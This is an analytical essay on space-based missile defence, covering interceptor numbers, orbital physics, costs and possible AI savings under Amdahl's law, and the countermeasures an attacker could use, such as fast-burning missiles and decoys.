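Stopping slow-burning missiles takes far fewer interceptors. Russia is replacing its SS-18s with another heavy liquid-fuel missile, the Sarmat, which Lair and colleagues assume burns for 245 seconds and then takes 100 seconds to release its warheads. If the defence can use all of that time, 2,906 interceptors are enough against a field of 34 silos. But an interceptor that arrives near the end would be too late to stop most of the warheads, perhaps nine out of ten. Requiring a hit before the motors burn out raises the number to about 6,300.

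### What a faster AI operator would save

The number of interceptors an AI operator would save by firing sooner depends on the missile. For comparison with Hami, Lair and colleagues consider four North Korean mobile missiles launched from a cluster of pads about a third of a kilometre wide. To show how much burn time matters, they assume the missiles burn for only 100 seconds, which North Korea may not be able to achieve now. The table uses interceptors that fly at 4 km per second, and its first and last rows extend their calculation.

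| Release time | What it would take | Hami, 110 missiles, 190-second burn | North Korea, 4 missiles, 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | Crew has 30 seconds to decide | about 51,400 | about 44,200 |
| 45 seconds | System fires at its first firing solution | 33,007 | 9,141 |
| 30 seconds | Faster, more sensitive satellites | 27,319 | 5,646 |
| 15 seconds | Breakthrough in sensing, with no time to decide | 22,985 | 3,830 |
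| 0 seconds | Impossible | about 19,600 | about 2,800 |

The most plausible gain is cutting the delay from 75 to 45 seconds, which saves about a third of the interceptors needed for Hami and four fifths of those for North Korea. Cutting another 30 seconds would save 30 percent of the remaining interceptors for Hami and 58 percent for North Korea. The savings are larger for North Korea because the first 30 seconds lengthen its 55-second window by more than half, but Hami's 145-second window by only a fifth.

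Against four of North Korea's existing Hwasong-18s, which burn for about 170 seconds, the formula gives about 1,800 interceptors at a release time of 45 seconds and 1,150 at 15 seconds. SpaceX could probably launch either constellation, and a fast operator and a limited defence look most promising in this case.

Even with a perfect operator, the defence would need about 19,600 interceptors against Hami. China could also more than cancel the reduction from using an AI operator by fitting faster-burning motors, though it would first have to redesign and replace the missiles there. If Hami's missiles burned for 100 seconds, a defence that fired after 30 seconds would need about 130,000 interceptors, and one that fired instantly would still need about 67,000.

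The formula underestimates how many interceptors are needed against such fast missiles because it leaves out the time interceptors take to accelerate. If they accelerate at ten times gravity, the 45-second figure for Hami's present missiles rises from 33,007 to about 44,000, and the figure for the fast-burning North Korean missiles rises from 9,141 to about 23,000.

Better accuracy might save more interceptors than faster firing. All of these constellations allow one shot per missile, and Lair and colleagues note that two shots would double their size. If misses are independent, interceptors with the present 55 percent hit rate need six shots per missile to let through less than 1 percent, or about 198,000 interceptors for Hami. With a 90 percent hit rate, two shots per missile and 66,000 interceptors would let through 1 percent. AI could raise the hit rate mostly by designing better sensors,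 thrusters and guidance. But nobody will know the starting hit rate until Golden Dome's first intercept tests.

### What one interceptor weighs

Faster interceptors would also make the constellation smaller, but each one would be much heavier. Wright shows why by starting with the 30 kg unfuelled kill vehicle and working outwards.

A rocket has to accelerate the fuel it has not burned yet as well as its payload, so its weight grows exponentially with the speed it has to gain. The rocket equation expresses this as

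starting mass ÷ final mass = *e*^(Δ*v* ÷ *u*)

where Δ*v* is the change in speed and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. The kill vehicle needs to change its speed by 2.5 km per second to steer into an accelerating missile, and its exhaust leaves at about 2.9 km per second. It therefore has to start out about 2.4 times as heavy as it finishes. After Wright allows for tanks, leftover fuel and the small thrusters that keep the vehicle pointing the right way, 30 kg becomes about 95 kg.

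The booster then has to push all 95 kg out of orbit. For a two-stage booster, Wright's equations give

interceptor mass = 95 kg ÷ (1.1 × *e*^(−Δ*v* ÷ 5.5) − 0.1)²

with Δ*v* in kilometres per second. Each interceptor also needs what engineers call a lifejacket, which protects and powers it in orbit and stays behind when it fires. Wright assumes that this adds 40 percent, although earlier studies assumed about 50 percent.

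The speed an interceptor needs depends on how far apart the satellites are. Wright considers 2,000 satellites, spaced evenly along 20 near-polar orbits 300 km up. To leave no gaps between 25 degrees latitude and the poles, each must cover a circle with a radius of about 500 km. The missile burns out about 100 km below the satellites, so the interceptor may have to travel about 510 km.

| Fired after launch | Time to reach the missile | Speed needed | Interceptor | Whole satellite |
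|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 seconds | 100 seconds | 6.6 km per second | 1,775 kg | 2,490 kg |
| 45 seconds | 130 seconds | 4.4 km per second | 610 kg | 855 kg |

This weight saving is probably the largest benefit AI could bring as operator, and it does not change the number of satellites.

AI could also help by designing a lighter kill vehicle. In Wright's calculation, each satellite's weight is proportional to that of its 30 kg kill vehicle, so each kilogram removed from the vehicle would take about 83 kg off the heavier satellite and nearly 30 kg off the lighter one. A 15 kg kill vehicle with the same abilities would halve the weight of the whole constellation.

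The same saving does much less to reduce the number of satellites. If engineers kept the satellite at 2,490 kg and used the lighter kill vehicle to gain speed, the interceptor would reach about 7.9 km per second instead of 6.6. The radius it could cover would grow from 500 km to only about 570 km, partly because it would spend more of its 100 seconds accelerating, and the constellation would shrink by only about a fifth.

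Lair and colleagues use Wright's equations to compare three interceptor speeds. For Hami, with a release time of 45 seconds, faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites but increase the total weight in orbit:

| Interceptor speed | Weight of each satellite | Satellites needed | Total weight in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km per second | 715 kg | 33,007 | about 23,600 tonnes |
| 6 km per second | 1,835 kg | 15,082 | about 27,700 tonnes |
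| 8 km per second | 5,420 kg | 8,604 | about 46,600 tonnes |

Even the lightest of these constellations would weigh nearly eight times as much as the 12,000 Starlink satellites that SpaceX originally planned, which the American Physical Society estimates would weigh 3,000 tonnes in total. The total weight is lowest at an interceptor speed of around 4 km per second, which the American Physical Society also found for its baseline design. Engineers might prefer a faster interceptor if satellites were expensive to build but cheap to launch.

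### Brilliant Swarms and the gaps between satellites

The satellites in Booz Allen's Brilliant Swarms proposal would weigh 40 to 80 kg, far less than any of these. The company said they would act as both sensors and interceptors, coordinating with one another to destroy missiles before the missiles could release decoys or multiple warheads. It proposed 2,000 satellites in 20 orbits, in groups of five so that several could engage a salvo.

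Weight is the most obvious problem, since Wright's fuelled kill vehicle is already heavier than the heaviest proposed satellite. The groups of five also leave gaps of about 2,100 km along each orbit, so each group has to cover a radius of about 950 km. An interceptor with 100 seconds cannot get that far at any weight, because even if its motor burned the whole way at 15 times the acceleration of gravity, the rate Wright assumes, it would travel only 735 km. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds could just make it, but the satellite would weigh nearly 20 tonnes.

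Booz Allen also planned to hit missiles in the "ascent phase", the short period after burnout when a missile releases its warheads and decoys. Wright allows 30 seconds for this. With evenly spaced satellites, the extra time reduces the weight to 745 kg with decision time and 500 kg without, which is still at least six times what the company proposed. Intercepting this late would probably not be worthwhile anyway, because some missiles release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. After burnout, the warheads are also moving fast enough to reach the United States, even if a collision throws them off target.

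Smaller interceptors would cover only part of the sky. Wright considers a 240 kg satellite, three times the weight of the largest one in the proposal. Its interceptor could gain only about 1.45 km per second and, if fired at 45 seconds, would cover a circle with a radius of 150 km. At 45 degrees latitude, 2,000 such satellites would cover less than 5 percent of the sky in groups of five, or 23 percent if evenly spaced.

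Wright concludes that partial coverage amounts to no coverage. Satellites follow predictable paths, and any country that can build a long-range missile can track them, so an attacker would only have to wait for a gap and launch through it. A defence that covered the whole sky but missed a fifth of its shots at random would instead force the attacker to send more missiles, which is the effect Peters wants from a limited defence.

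Evenly spaced satellites would be about 420 km apart along each orbit, and each would cover a circle 300 km wide. A gap in coverage would therefore pass over any launch site at this latitude at least once every 55 seconds, so even a country already under attack, with limited choice of when to launch, could fire through one.

Partial coverage would offer some protection against an accidental launch, which would not be timed to a gap in coverage. An evenly spaced constellation of 2,000 of these satellites would have had about a 23 percent chance of having one in position, which seems low for that many satellites.

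Closing the gaps with interceptors of this size would take about 14,000 satellites, and in most places they could still engage only one missile at a time. Wright's heavier satellites would close the gaps with 2,000, but an attacker can overwhelm them by firing two or three missiles together. Engaging five missiles anywhere would take five of these heavier satellites at every point, or 10,000 in total.

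### Why the estimates differ

For a salvo of ten missiles, published estimates range from 4,000 interceptors to 100,000. In the best-known estimate, published in May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office found that 7,800 satellites in near-polar orbits could engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The office wanted two shots at each missile, so 20 interceptors had to be within reach at all times (quoted in The War Zone, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would mean building about 30,000.

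| Source | Missiles in the salvo | Burn time | Release time | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society, liquid fuel | 10 | 289 seconds | 65 or 95 seconds | 4,000 or 5,500 | 400 or 550 |
| American Physical Society, solid fuel | 10 | 170 seconds | 45 or 75 seconds | 16,000 or 36,000 | 1,600 or 3,600 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 10, with two shots each | 3 to 5 minutes | about 15 seconds, as Lair and colleagues infer | 7,800 | 780 |
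| Lair and colleagues, Hami | 110 | 190 seconds | 45 seconds | 33,007 | 300 |
| Pimpale | 10 | not given | not given | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they assume attacks of different sizes. A year earlier, the Congressional Budget Office had based its estimates on constellations of 1,300 and 2,000 interceptors, from studies published in 2004 and 2012, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). The 2012 study, by the National Academies, considered an attack by only one missile. The type of missile matters about as much. The American Physical Society's figures for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 are four to seven times its figures for the older liquid-fuel Hwasong-15.

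It is less obvious why the American Physical Society estimates 1,600 interceptors for one Hwasong-18 when Lair and colleagues estimate only 300 for each missile at Hami. The American Physical Society assumes the interceptor has 120 seconds to reach the missile. Using that time in the Canavan-Teller formula, with orbits that reach 45 degrees latitude, gives about 500 interceptors. Allowing for the interceptor's acceleration raises this to about 725. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the American Physical Society's stricter standard, which requires at least one interceptor within reach at every moment, while the formula calculates how many are needed to have one within reach on average.

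The stricter standard is better for a defence meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete, because an attacker who can track the satellites will launch when the fewest are within reach, however high the average. The American Physical Society's estimate is still optimistic in other ways. Its constellation would not protect Alaska or cities in the northern United States, because interceptors would have to hit missiles aimed there earlier. By the formula, protecting the northern cities from the Hwasong-18 would take about a fifth more interceptors, and protecting Alaska almost half more. The constellation's orbits also do not reach far enough north to cover missiles launched from Russia's current sites.

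The assumptions behind the budget office's figure are harder to identify. With 4 km per second interceptors, a 180-second burn and a release time of 15 seconds, the formula gives about 7,500 interceptors for two shots at ten missiles anywhere on Earth. That supports the inference by Lair and colleagues that the office assumed a very fast release. But interceptors travelling at 6 km per second and fired after about 70 seconds would give much the same number, and the American Physical Society's method gives 8,000 for two shots at ten slow Hwasong-15s. If the office assumed slow missiles, its constellation would be much too small for the solid-fuel missiles North Korea is now deploying.

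Pimpale's 10,000 interceptors per missile looks far too high for present missiles. By the American Physical Society's method, his 100,000 interceptors could engage about 28 solid-fuel missiles if time were allowed for a decision, or about 62 if not, assuming every shot hit. By the formula, they could engage about 330 missiles from Hami. His figure is closer to what the American Physical Society's method would give for a missile that burned for 100 seconds. He may therefore understate what his constellation could do when first completed, but be about right if a rival had replaced its missiles with faster-burning ones during construction.

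General Guetlein rejects the outside estimates. "They're not estimating what I'm building," he told lawmakers, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). He may be right, since the Pentagon has not published its design and the budget office had to create its own. The office calls its version a "middle ground" between more limited and more ambitious alternatives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. But the Pentagon's design must still put interceptors within reach of a launch site.

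Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute told Defense One that prototypes could not settle whether such a defence could keep up with a growing threat, because "scalability is a matter of orbital mechanics". Better AI could lower the number of interceptors needed per missile by firing sooner, hitting more often or finding better orbits, but the total would still grow in proportion to the number of missiles. If China dug ten more silos at Hami, the defence would need about 3,000 more interceptors by the formula. The American Physical Society's method for the slightly faster-burning Hwasong-18 gives at least 16,000 more interceptors for ten more missiles.

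## Whether AI could make the system affordable

General Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system doing roughly what Trump's order asked for would cost about $1.2 trillion. Interceptors in orbit would account for about 60 percent of that.

Guetlein's figure runs through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, while CBO's covers 20 years. The Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system or intending to buy some of the weapons with money from other budgets. Interceptors in orbit account for most of the gap but not all of it. Defense One reports that CBO's system would still cost $448 billion without them.

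Todd Harrison's cost estimates for Golden Dome range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, and the space-based interceptors account for most of that range. His earlier estimate was higher, as the title of Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) indicates.

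CBO estimates that one interceptor satellite would cost $22 million, The War Zone reports. Launch makes up less than 5 percent of the estimated cost of the space layer, because CBO expects launches on new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship to cost $500 per kilogram. The 2004 and 2012 studies that CBO used a year earlier assumed about $22,000 per kilogram, and launch made up about 40 percent of their totals, based on figures reported by the defence news site C4ISRNET. On paper, cheaper rockets have already removed much of the old cost. Most of what remains is the price of the satellites, so AI would have to make the difference by engineering cheaper ones.

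### One constellation at five prices

Lair and colleagues calculate that 27,319 satellites of 715 kg each could engage the 110 missiles at Hami if the defence fired 30 seconds after the missiles launched. They assume each interceptor costs $1.3 million and launching the satellites costs $4,200 per kilogram, roughly what SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9.

- Interceptors: 27,319 × $1.3 million = $35.5 billion
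- Launch: 27,319 × 715 kg × $4,200 = $82 billion
- Total: about $118 billion

Replacing a fifth of the satellites each year would cost about $24 billion. Over 20 years, the owner would buy the whole constellation roughly four times. Only the two prices change in the table.

| Price of one interceptor | Launch price per kg | First constellation | Replacement per year | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
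| $100,000 (Pimpale's guess for the 2030s) | $100 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| $1.3 million | $857 | $52 billion | $10 billion | $210 billion |
| $1.3 million | $4,200 | $118 billion | $24 billion | $470 billion |
| $12 million (Booz Allen's proposal, including development) | $4,200 | $410 billion | $82 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| $30 million | $4,200 | $900 billion | $180 billion | $3.6 trillion |

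A kilogram reportedly costs SpaceX itself $857. Most of the difference between that and $4,200 is presumably SpaceX's margin, which competition might reduce but better engineering would not. The $30 million is close to the 2027 price of an SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched missile that destroys warheads in space. The comparison is imperfect because the missile's price includes a large booster to lift it from the sea, while an orbiting interceptor needs a satellite to keep it working for five years. Each kill vehicle on the American interceptors in Alaska cost even more, about $60 million in today's money, though the government bought few of them.

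Nobody has built an interceptor of this kind for anything like $1.3 million. Lair and colleagues call that figure the extreme low end and chose it to be generous to the defence. The cost varies almost 200-fold between the cheapest and most expensive rows. An AI operator has much less effect on the total. Firing at 30 seconds instead of 45 would save about $24 billion on the first constellation at the middle prices.

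### Which costs are engineering

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, without any progress in robotics. His evidence is the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers, plus propellant, test sites and test hardware |
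| Overheads | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance, sales |
| Cost of what they sell | 31–51% | Technicians, materials, bought-in parts, launch operations, some engineering |

AI could do most of the work in the overheads row and much of the research and development. The last row is harder to automate because someone still has to weld tanks, shake satellites on a test stand and load propellant.

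But these are small companies developing new rockets and selling few of them, so their engineers' pay makes up a large share of their spending. A constellation would spread development costs over many more units. Suppose an interceptor costs $20 billion to develop. If the government buys 100 of them, development adds $200 million to the price of each. If it buys 27,319, development adds about $730,000, so even AI that did all the development for free would barely lower the price of a $30 million interceptor. Similarly, an order for tens of thousands of Pimpale's star trackers would bring their price down with or without AI, so the savings from mass production and from cheaper engineering overlap.

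In 1991 government auditors expected 4,600 Brilliant Pebbles interceptors to cost $2.5 billion, plus $3.9 billion for overhead such as facility integration, project management and contract fees. AI might do a lot of that work. Without the extra $3.9 billion, each Pebble would have cost $1.3 million in today's money instead of $3.4 million. The example uses the $1.3 million figure, so it already leaves out most of the overhead that AI is supposed to make cheap.

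### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, describes the limit. Speeding up one part of a job can never make the whole job faster than the parts left alone. The same arithmetic works for money. If AI affects a share *f* of the cost and makes that share *s* times cheaper, then

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*

However large *s* becomes, the cost never falls below 1 − *f*. For an interceptor that costs $30 million today:

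| Share of the cost that AI affects | AI makes that share ten times cheaper | AI makes it free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $16.5 million | $15 million |
| 70% | $11.1 million | $9 million |
| 90% | $5.7 million | $3 million |
| 96% | $4.1 million | $1.2 million |

If AI made all the research and overheads at Pimpale's two companies free, their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. His factor of ten requires AI to eliminate 90 percent of the cost, so it would also have to remove most of the remaining costs. The price of bought-in parts includes the suppliers' own design work and compliance, so AI could affect a larger share of costs than either company's accounts show. Including those savings probably brings the reduction above a factor of three, but it is hard to see how it could reach ten without robots. Getting from $30 million to $1.3 million would take a factor of 23.

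Pimpale himself applies the law to time. He writes that even infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a weapons programme once the engineers were waiting for experiments. If a programme takes three years to design and two years to build and fly test vehicles, AI that designs instantly would shorten it from five years to two.

The law assumes that the product stays the same, so engineers can get around the limit by redesigning the product to remove the expensive part. SpaceX did this with launch by landing and reusing its boosters instead of building a new one for every flight. AI's best chance of a very large saving is probably a similar redesign of the interceptor. Thrusters and their controls are an obvious place to start, because they make up about half the weight of Wright's unfuelled kill vehicle. Halving the kill vehicle's weight would cut the launch bill in the example from $82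 billion to $41 billion.

### AI in the design office in 2026

AI is closest to doing this work in electronics. In *From Prompt to Prototype*, Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design a satellite-navigation antenna with its filter and amplifier on a single circuit board. The agent wrote scripts to run three professional design programs and produced a design that a factory could make. The engineers wrote the specification, decided the trade-offs and reviewed the results.

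AI lags in mechanical design. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 100 computer-aided design (CAD) tasks, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 61 percent overall and 85 percent on the drawing tasks. The scores include partial credit for nearly correct shapes, which are of little use to a machinist. *CADWorld* (Ma, Li and Li, 2026) is a harder test, in which agents had to work a CAD program through its screen, as a person does, on 200 tasks that included assembly and stress analysis. The strongest agent completed 17.5 percent of the tasks, while human experts completed 87 percent.

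Some of that gap may come from operating software through the screen, since the antenna agent did well with scripts. These tests also keep agents inside one program, whereas real projects move between many. *EngiWorld* (2026) is an attempt to test agents on such work, with 1,301 tasks across 26 programs. *RocketAgent* (2026) describes an agent for designing the thrust chambers of liquid-fuel rocket engines.

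Given how fast AI has improved at programming, it would be unwise to bet against it being able to do mechanical design before the 2030s. Design ability is probably the part of Pimpale's forecast that deserves the least scepticism. But the cost of 27,319 interceptors depends mostly on what happens after the design is finished.

### Factories and rockets

The closest American evidence on making military satellites in quantity comes from the Space Development Agency, whose tracking satellites would guide the interceptors. The agency expected prices to fall as it bought more. *Missile Warning Satellites*, a 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that prices were well below what the Pentagon used to pay for satellites, but varied widely between contractors and did not fall consistently from one batch to the next. In December 2025 the agency ordered 72 more tracking satellites,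 which carry sensors but no interceptors, for about $3.5 billion, or nearly $49 million each.

The Pentagon's cost analysts had predicted this. Repetition normally lowers a factory's cost per unit by a constant percentage each time total output doubles, but the agency changes the design with every batch, which restarts the process. If a company had built 100 interceptors at $30 million each and then cut the cost by 15 percent with each doubling, the 27,319th would cost about $8 million. That is a bigger saving than AI would produce by eliminating half the cost, but it requires keeping the same design.

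AI may raise production costs by making redesign easier, because engineers will change the design more often and manufacturers will have to relearn how to build it. A defence that has to keep up with an enemy's countermeasures cannot keep one design for long anyway. AI might shorten the relearning by planning production lines and catching faults earlier, though GAO attributes the delays mostly to ordinary problems, such as a shared component that had to be redesigned and retested.

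The Missile Defense Agency wants a ground-based interceptor that costs less than $750,000 and will accept slightly worse performance to get it, according to DefenseScoop. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million on average. This trade-off is worse in orbit, because a weapon that misses more often needs more shots, and each additional shot per missile at Hami requires another 27,319 satellites.

Launch capacity is another obstacle. SpaceX told investors in 2026 that it put 2,213 tonnes into orbit in 2025, on 170 launches. At that rate, launching the example's satellites, which weigh about 19,500 tonnes, would take almost nine years, and the replacements would need another 3,900 tonnes a year for as long as the defence existed. Falcon 9 is not a practical way to launch this much. Starship might be, but SpaceX warns in the same document that its growth depends on developing Starship at scale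 and that the schedule could slip. SpaceX would also need the same rockets for its own satellites and orbiting data centres.

### Nitze's test

The cost of countering each missile an adversary adds matters more than whether the United States can pay for a first constellation. Paul Nitze's rule was that adding to a defence must cost less than it costs the adversary to overcome the addition. Guetlein accepts something like this rule. He told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work in the long run.

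For the Hami silo field, the constellation has about 248 satellites per missile, so each additional silo requires about 248 more satellites, plus their replacements.

| Price of one interceptor | Launch price per kg | Defence's cost per added missile | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $4,200 | $8.2 billion | $33 billion |
| $1.3 million | $4,200 | $1.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| $1.3 million | $857 | $475 million | $1.9 billion |
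| $100,000 | $100 | $43 million | $170 million |

Based on CBO's figures, the cost is about $66 billion over 20 years with two shots at each missile. China does not publish its missile prices, but a missile with its silo and warhead probably costs tens of millions of dollars.

If China's missile costs $50 million, which is a guess, then to break even over 20 years the defence would have to build each interceptor and put it in orbit for about $50,000. That is an 86-fold reduction from the $4.3 million in the original example. Launching a 715 kg interceptor at Pimpale's $100 per kilogram would cost $71,500, which is already too much. So even at his prices the defence would not break even unless the interceptors also became much lighter, lasted much longer than five years or hit more missiles each. Counting the upkeep of China's missile would make the required reduction somewhat smaller. Counting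 a second shot at each missile would double it, and cheap anti-satellite weapons would make breaking even harder still.

Canavan and Teller's claim that Brilliant Pebbles could pass assumed that an SS-18 takes about 600 seconds from launch to release its last warhead. Lair and colleagues put the real figure below 360 seconds. If the defence takes 30 seconds to release its interceptors, that correction alone roughly triples the number needed. The defence still does best against Russia's new Sarmat, at an upfront cost of about $335 million for each missile added, but that estimate assumes interceptors can arrive after most of the warheads have been released.

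AI would make missiles cheaper as well. If it cut both sides' costs equally, the cost ratio would not change and the defence would still lose. Pimpale's argument needs the rival's costs to stay high while the leader's collapse, but a rival whose AI is a year or two behind would get most of the same savings on design and paperwork. Amdahl's law helps the defence somewhat, because much of the cost of a nuclear missile is in concrete, fissile material and guarding the site, which AI engineering would hardly reduce. But the attacker starts so far ahead on cost that it could do without any savings.

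A rich country can decide to pay for a defence against a poor one even if that defence fails Nitze's test. To stop four of North Korea's present solid-fuel missiles, the United States would need about 1,800 interceptors by the Canavan-Teller formula, or about 6,400 by the American Physical Society's stricter method. At today's launch prices, the first constellation would cost between $8 billion and $210 billion, depending on the method and on whether an interceptor costs $1.3 million or $30 million. Each missile that North Korea added would then cost the United States at least another $2 billion. The United States could afford that for quite a while, especially if AI brought the price towards the lower end. It could not afford to do the same against China, which has the money and the factories to keep adding missiles.

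## How an attacker could get past the defence

Adding missiles is the most obvious way to beat a defence in orbit, but probably not the cheapest. Soviet scientists studied the alternatives in the 1980s, when they expected to face an American defence in space. Lair and colleagues describe the Soviet plan, drawing on a 1986 book by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov and two colleagues. The Soviet Union would attack the shield's satellites and modify its own missiles to get past the rest, rather than copy the shield. The Soviets called this an "asymmetric response". Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly said that China would do the same. Most of the countermeasures a shield would face in the 2030s are therefore about 40 years old, and a state with weak AI would not have to invent them.

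Many of these measures cost payload, the weight of warheads and other equipment that a missile can carry. An example in Wright and Fetter (2026), *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, leads to a simple rule for when that price is worth paying. Suppose a countermeasure leaves a missile with a share *k* of its usual warheads but raises each warhead's chance of getting through from *p* to *q*. More warheads arrive on average if

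*k* × *q* > *p*

If a countermeasure requires an attacker to give up two-thirds of its warheads but guarantees that the rest arrive, it helps only against a defence that would otherwise stop more than two-thirds of them. The stronger the defence, the more warheads it makes sense to give up to evade it.

### Outrunning the interceptors

A missile that burns out sooner gives interceptors less time to reach it. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5 percent heavier. The Fletcher panel, which advised the Reagan administration on missile defence, reportedly heard that a missile could burn out in 60 seconds if it gave up less than 20 percent of its payload. By the rule above, a missile that kept 80 percent of its warheads and was sure to get them through would be worth building against any defence that would otherwise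 stop more than one warhead in five.

If China cut the burn time of the missiles in its Hami silo field from 190 seconds to 100, the defence would need nearly five times as many interceptors. At 60 seconds, adding interceptors would no longer help. A missile that burns so quickly might finish about 100 km up, so an interceptor orbiting at 300 km would have to descend 200 km to reach it. The 4 km per second interceptor that the American Physical Society assumes would take about 70 seconds to do this, so even an AI operator that fired at the moment of launch would be too late.

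Russia reportedly designed the Topol-M missile to burn much faster than its predecessor, the Topol, whose motors burn for 186 seconds, but Garwin's 100-second missile is still hypothetical. The main drawback of building it would probably be the time it took. China would have to design a new missile, test it and replace the ones it has only just put into its silos. American infrared satellites could measure the burn time in every flight test, so the defender would have some warning that its constellation was going out of date. Its best response would be to keep using the constellation for as long as it was useful and prepare to stop more warheads later in flight.

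An attacker can reduce the number of warheads lost to a single hit by giving each warhead its own small motor. A missile with several warheads normally carries them on a small final stage called a bus, which manoeuvres between releases and can take minutes to finish. An interceptor that hits the bus early stops every warhead still on board. With separate motors, the warheads can all leave at once after the missile's main motors burn out, and a later hit stops only one of them. The defender therefore has to hit the missile before burnout, which more than doubles the size of the constellation needed against Russia's Sarmat. Russia tested separate motors in 2017, and Wright notes that its new Yars-M missile reportedly uses them. Some analysts think China's DF-61 does too, though they infer this from the missile's name. The motors add weight, so the missile carries fewer warheads.

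Unarmed rockets are a cheaper way to use up interceptors than armed ones. The Soviet list included missiles with no warhead and only crude guidance, and the American Physical Society counts decoy rockets among the countermeasures that states have already fielded. A defence in orbit needs as many extra satellites for an unarmed rocket as for an armed one, so each decoy added at Hami could cost the defender more than $1 billion, even with cheap interceptors.

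How convincing the lure has to be depends on when the defence fires. Each stage of the Topol burns for about a minute, so a lure with only a first stage would look real to a defence that fired at 45 seconds. A defence that waited until 75 seconds would detect that no second stage had lit, but waiting requires a constellation about 50% larger to defend against missiles from Hami. An AI operator might avoid this choice if it could recognise a lure by its plume. The attacker could then use first stages from retired missiles, whose plumes would be genuine. Lair and colleagues also imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets that resemble the first stage of its DF-31 missile, to deplete the constellation in peacetime. A system that fired very early and almost automatically would be most vulnerable to this.

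An attacker could also time its launches to create and use a gap in the defence. Missiles launched from a silo field could use up the interceptors overhead, leaving a gap that moves along their orbit. Mobile launchers further along could fire through it a little later. Lair and colleagues think a constellation with several overlapping orbital tracks could cope with this.

Missiles can also swerve while their motors burn, which makes interceptors use more steering fuel. They can release their warheads before the final stage has finished burning, or fly on flatter paths that keep them inside the atmosphere for longer, though flatter paths reduce their range and heat them more. Dimming a missile's plume, a measure on the Soviet list, would probably not hide it today, since American warning satellites could already track aircraft using their afterburners in the 1980s.

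### Decoys, and warheads that look like decoys

A missile that survives the boost phase can release decoys. The simplest are balloons of metal-coated plastic, shaped and treated to resemble a warhead on radar and in infrared and visible light. They weigh little, so one missile can carry many. The spent final stage, insulation scraps and other debris fly with them.

Instead of building accurate copies of the warhead, the attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty ones, a technique usually called anti-simulation. It can also give each balloon a different shape, coating or temperature, so that the defender has no standard appearance to look for. A large enough balloon would hide the warhead's exact position, so a kill vehicle might pass through the balloon without hitting the warhead squarely.

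Less advanced states could use these methods. In 1999, American intelligence agencies judged that Russia and China had worked on countermeasures for decades and would probably sell the technology. They expected newer missile states to have countermeasures by the time they tested long-range missiles. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which would scatter fragments that look like warheads on radar. In June 2024 it tested what it said was a missile with three warheads and a decoy, although the test probably failed.

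AI can help only if the sensors record some difference between a warhead and a decoy. Suppose the defence scores each object using all its sensor data, and the scores for warheads and for decoys each follow a bell curve. How well the defence can tell them apart depends on the separation, which is the gap between the average warhead score and the average decoy score, divided by the standard deviation within each group. The table assumes one warhead among 100 decoys, a required 99 percent chance of targeting the warhead, and four shots at each target.

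| Separation | Decoys the defence must also attack | Kill vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 400 |
| 1 | 91 | 367 |
| 2 | 63 | 255 |
| 3 | 25 | 104 |
| 4 | 5 | 23 |

Better software could combine weak clues that older systems ignored, such as a slight wobble, a rate of cooling or a faint change in the radar echo. If the clues are independent and equally strong, the separation grows with the square root of their number, so 16 clues with a separation of 1 each would give a combined separation of 4. The defence would then need 23 kill vehicles instead of 367. An AI operator might well achieve this against carelessly made decoys.

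If warheads and decoys produce the same distribution of measurements across all 16 clues, even a perfect classifier can only guess. Looking at the same object for longer doesn't help much either if the attacker deliberately varies the objects, because the defence would only learn more precisely that one balloon is warmer than another.

Current hardware also limits what software could do. According to the American Physical Society, the American kill vehicle detects the warhead and the objects around it as points of light from about a minute before impact, and can resolve their shapes only in the last few seconds. After it separates from its booster, it can make little use of radar data. AI could design better sensors, and the next American interceptor should have better communications.

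AI might also make it affordable to attack every object. The Next Generation Interceptor, the planned American replacement, will carry several kill vehicles. Pimpale's plan relies on interceptors that carry tens of them, and he cites an earlier American programme that explored kill vehicles weighing only ten pounds (4.5 kg). He thinks cheap interceptors of this kind could very probably stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

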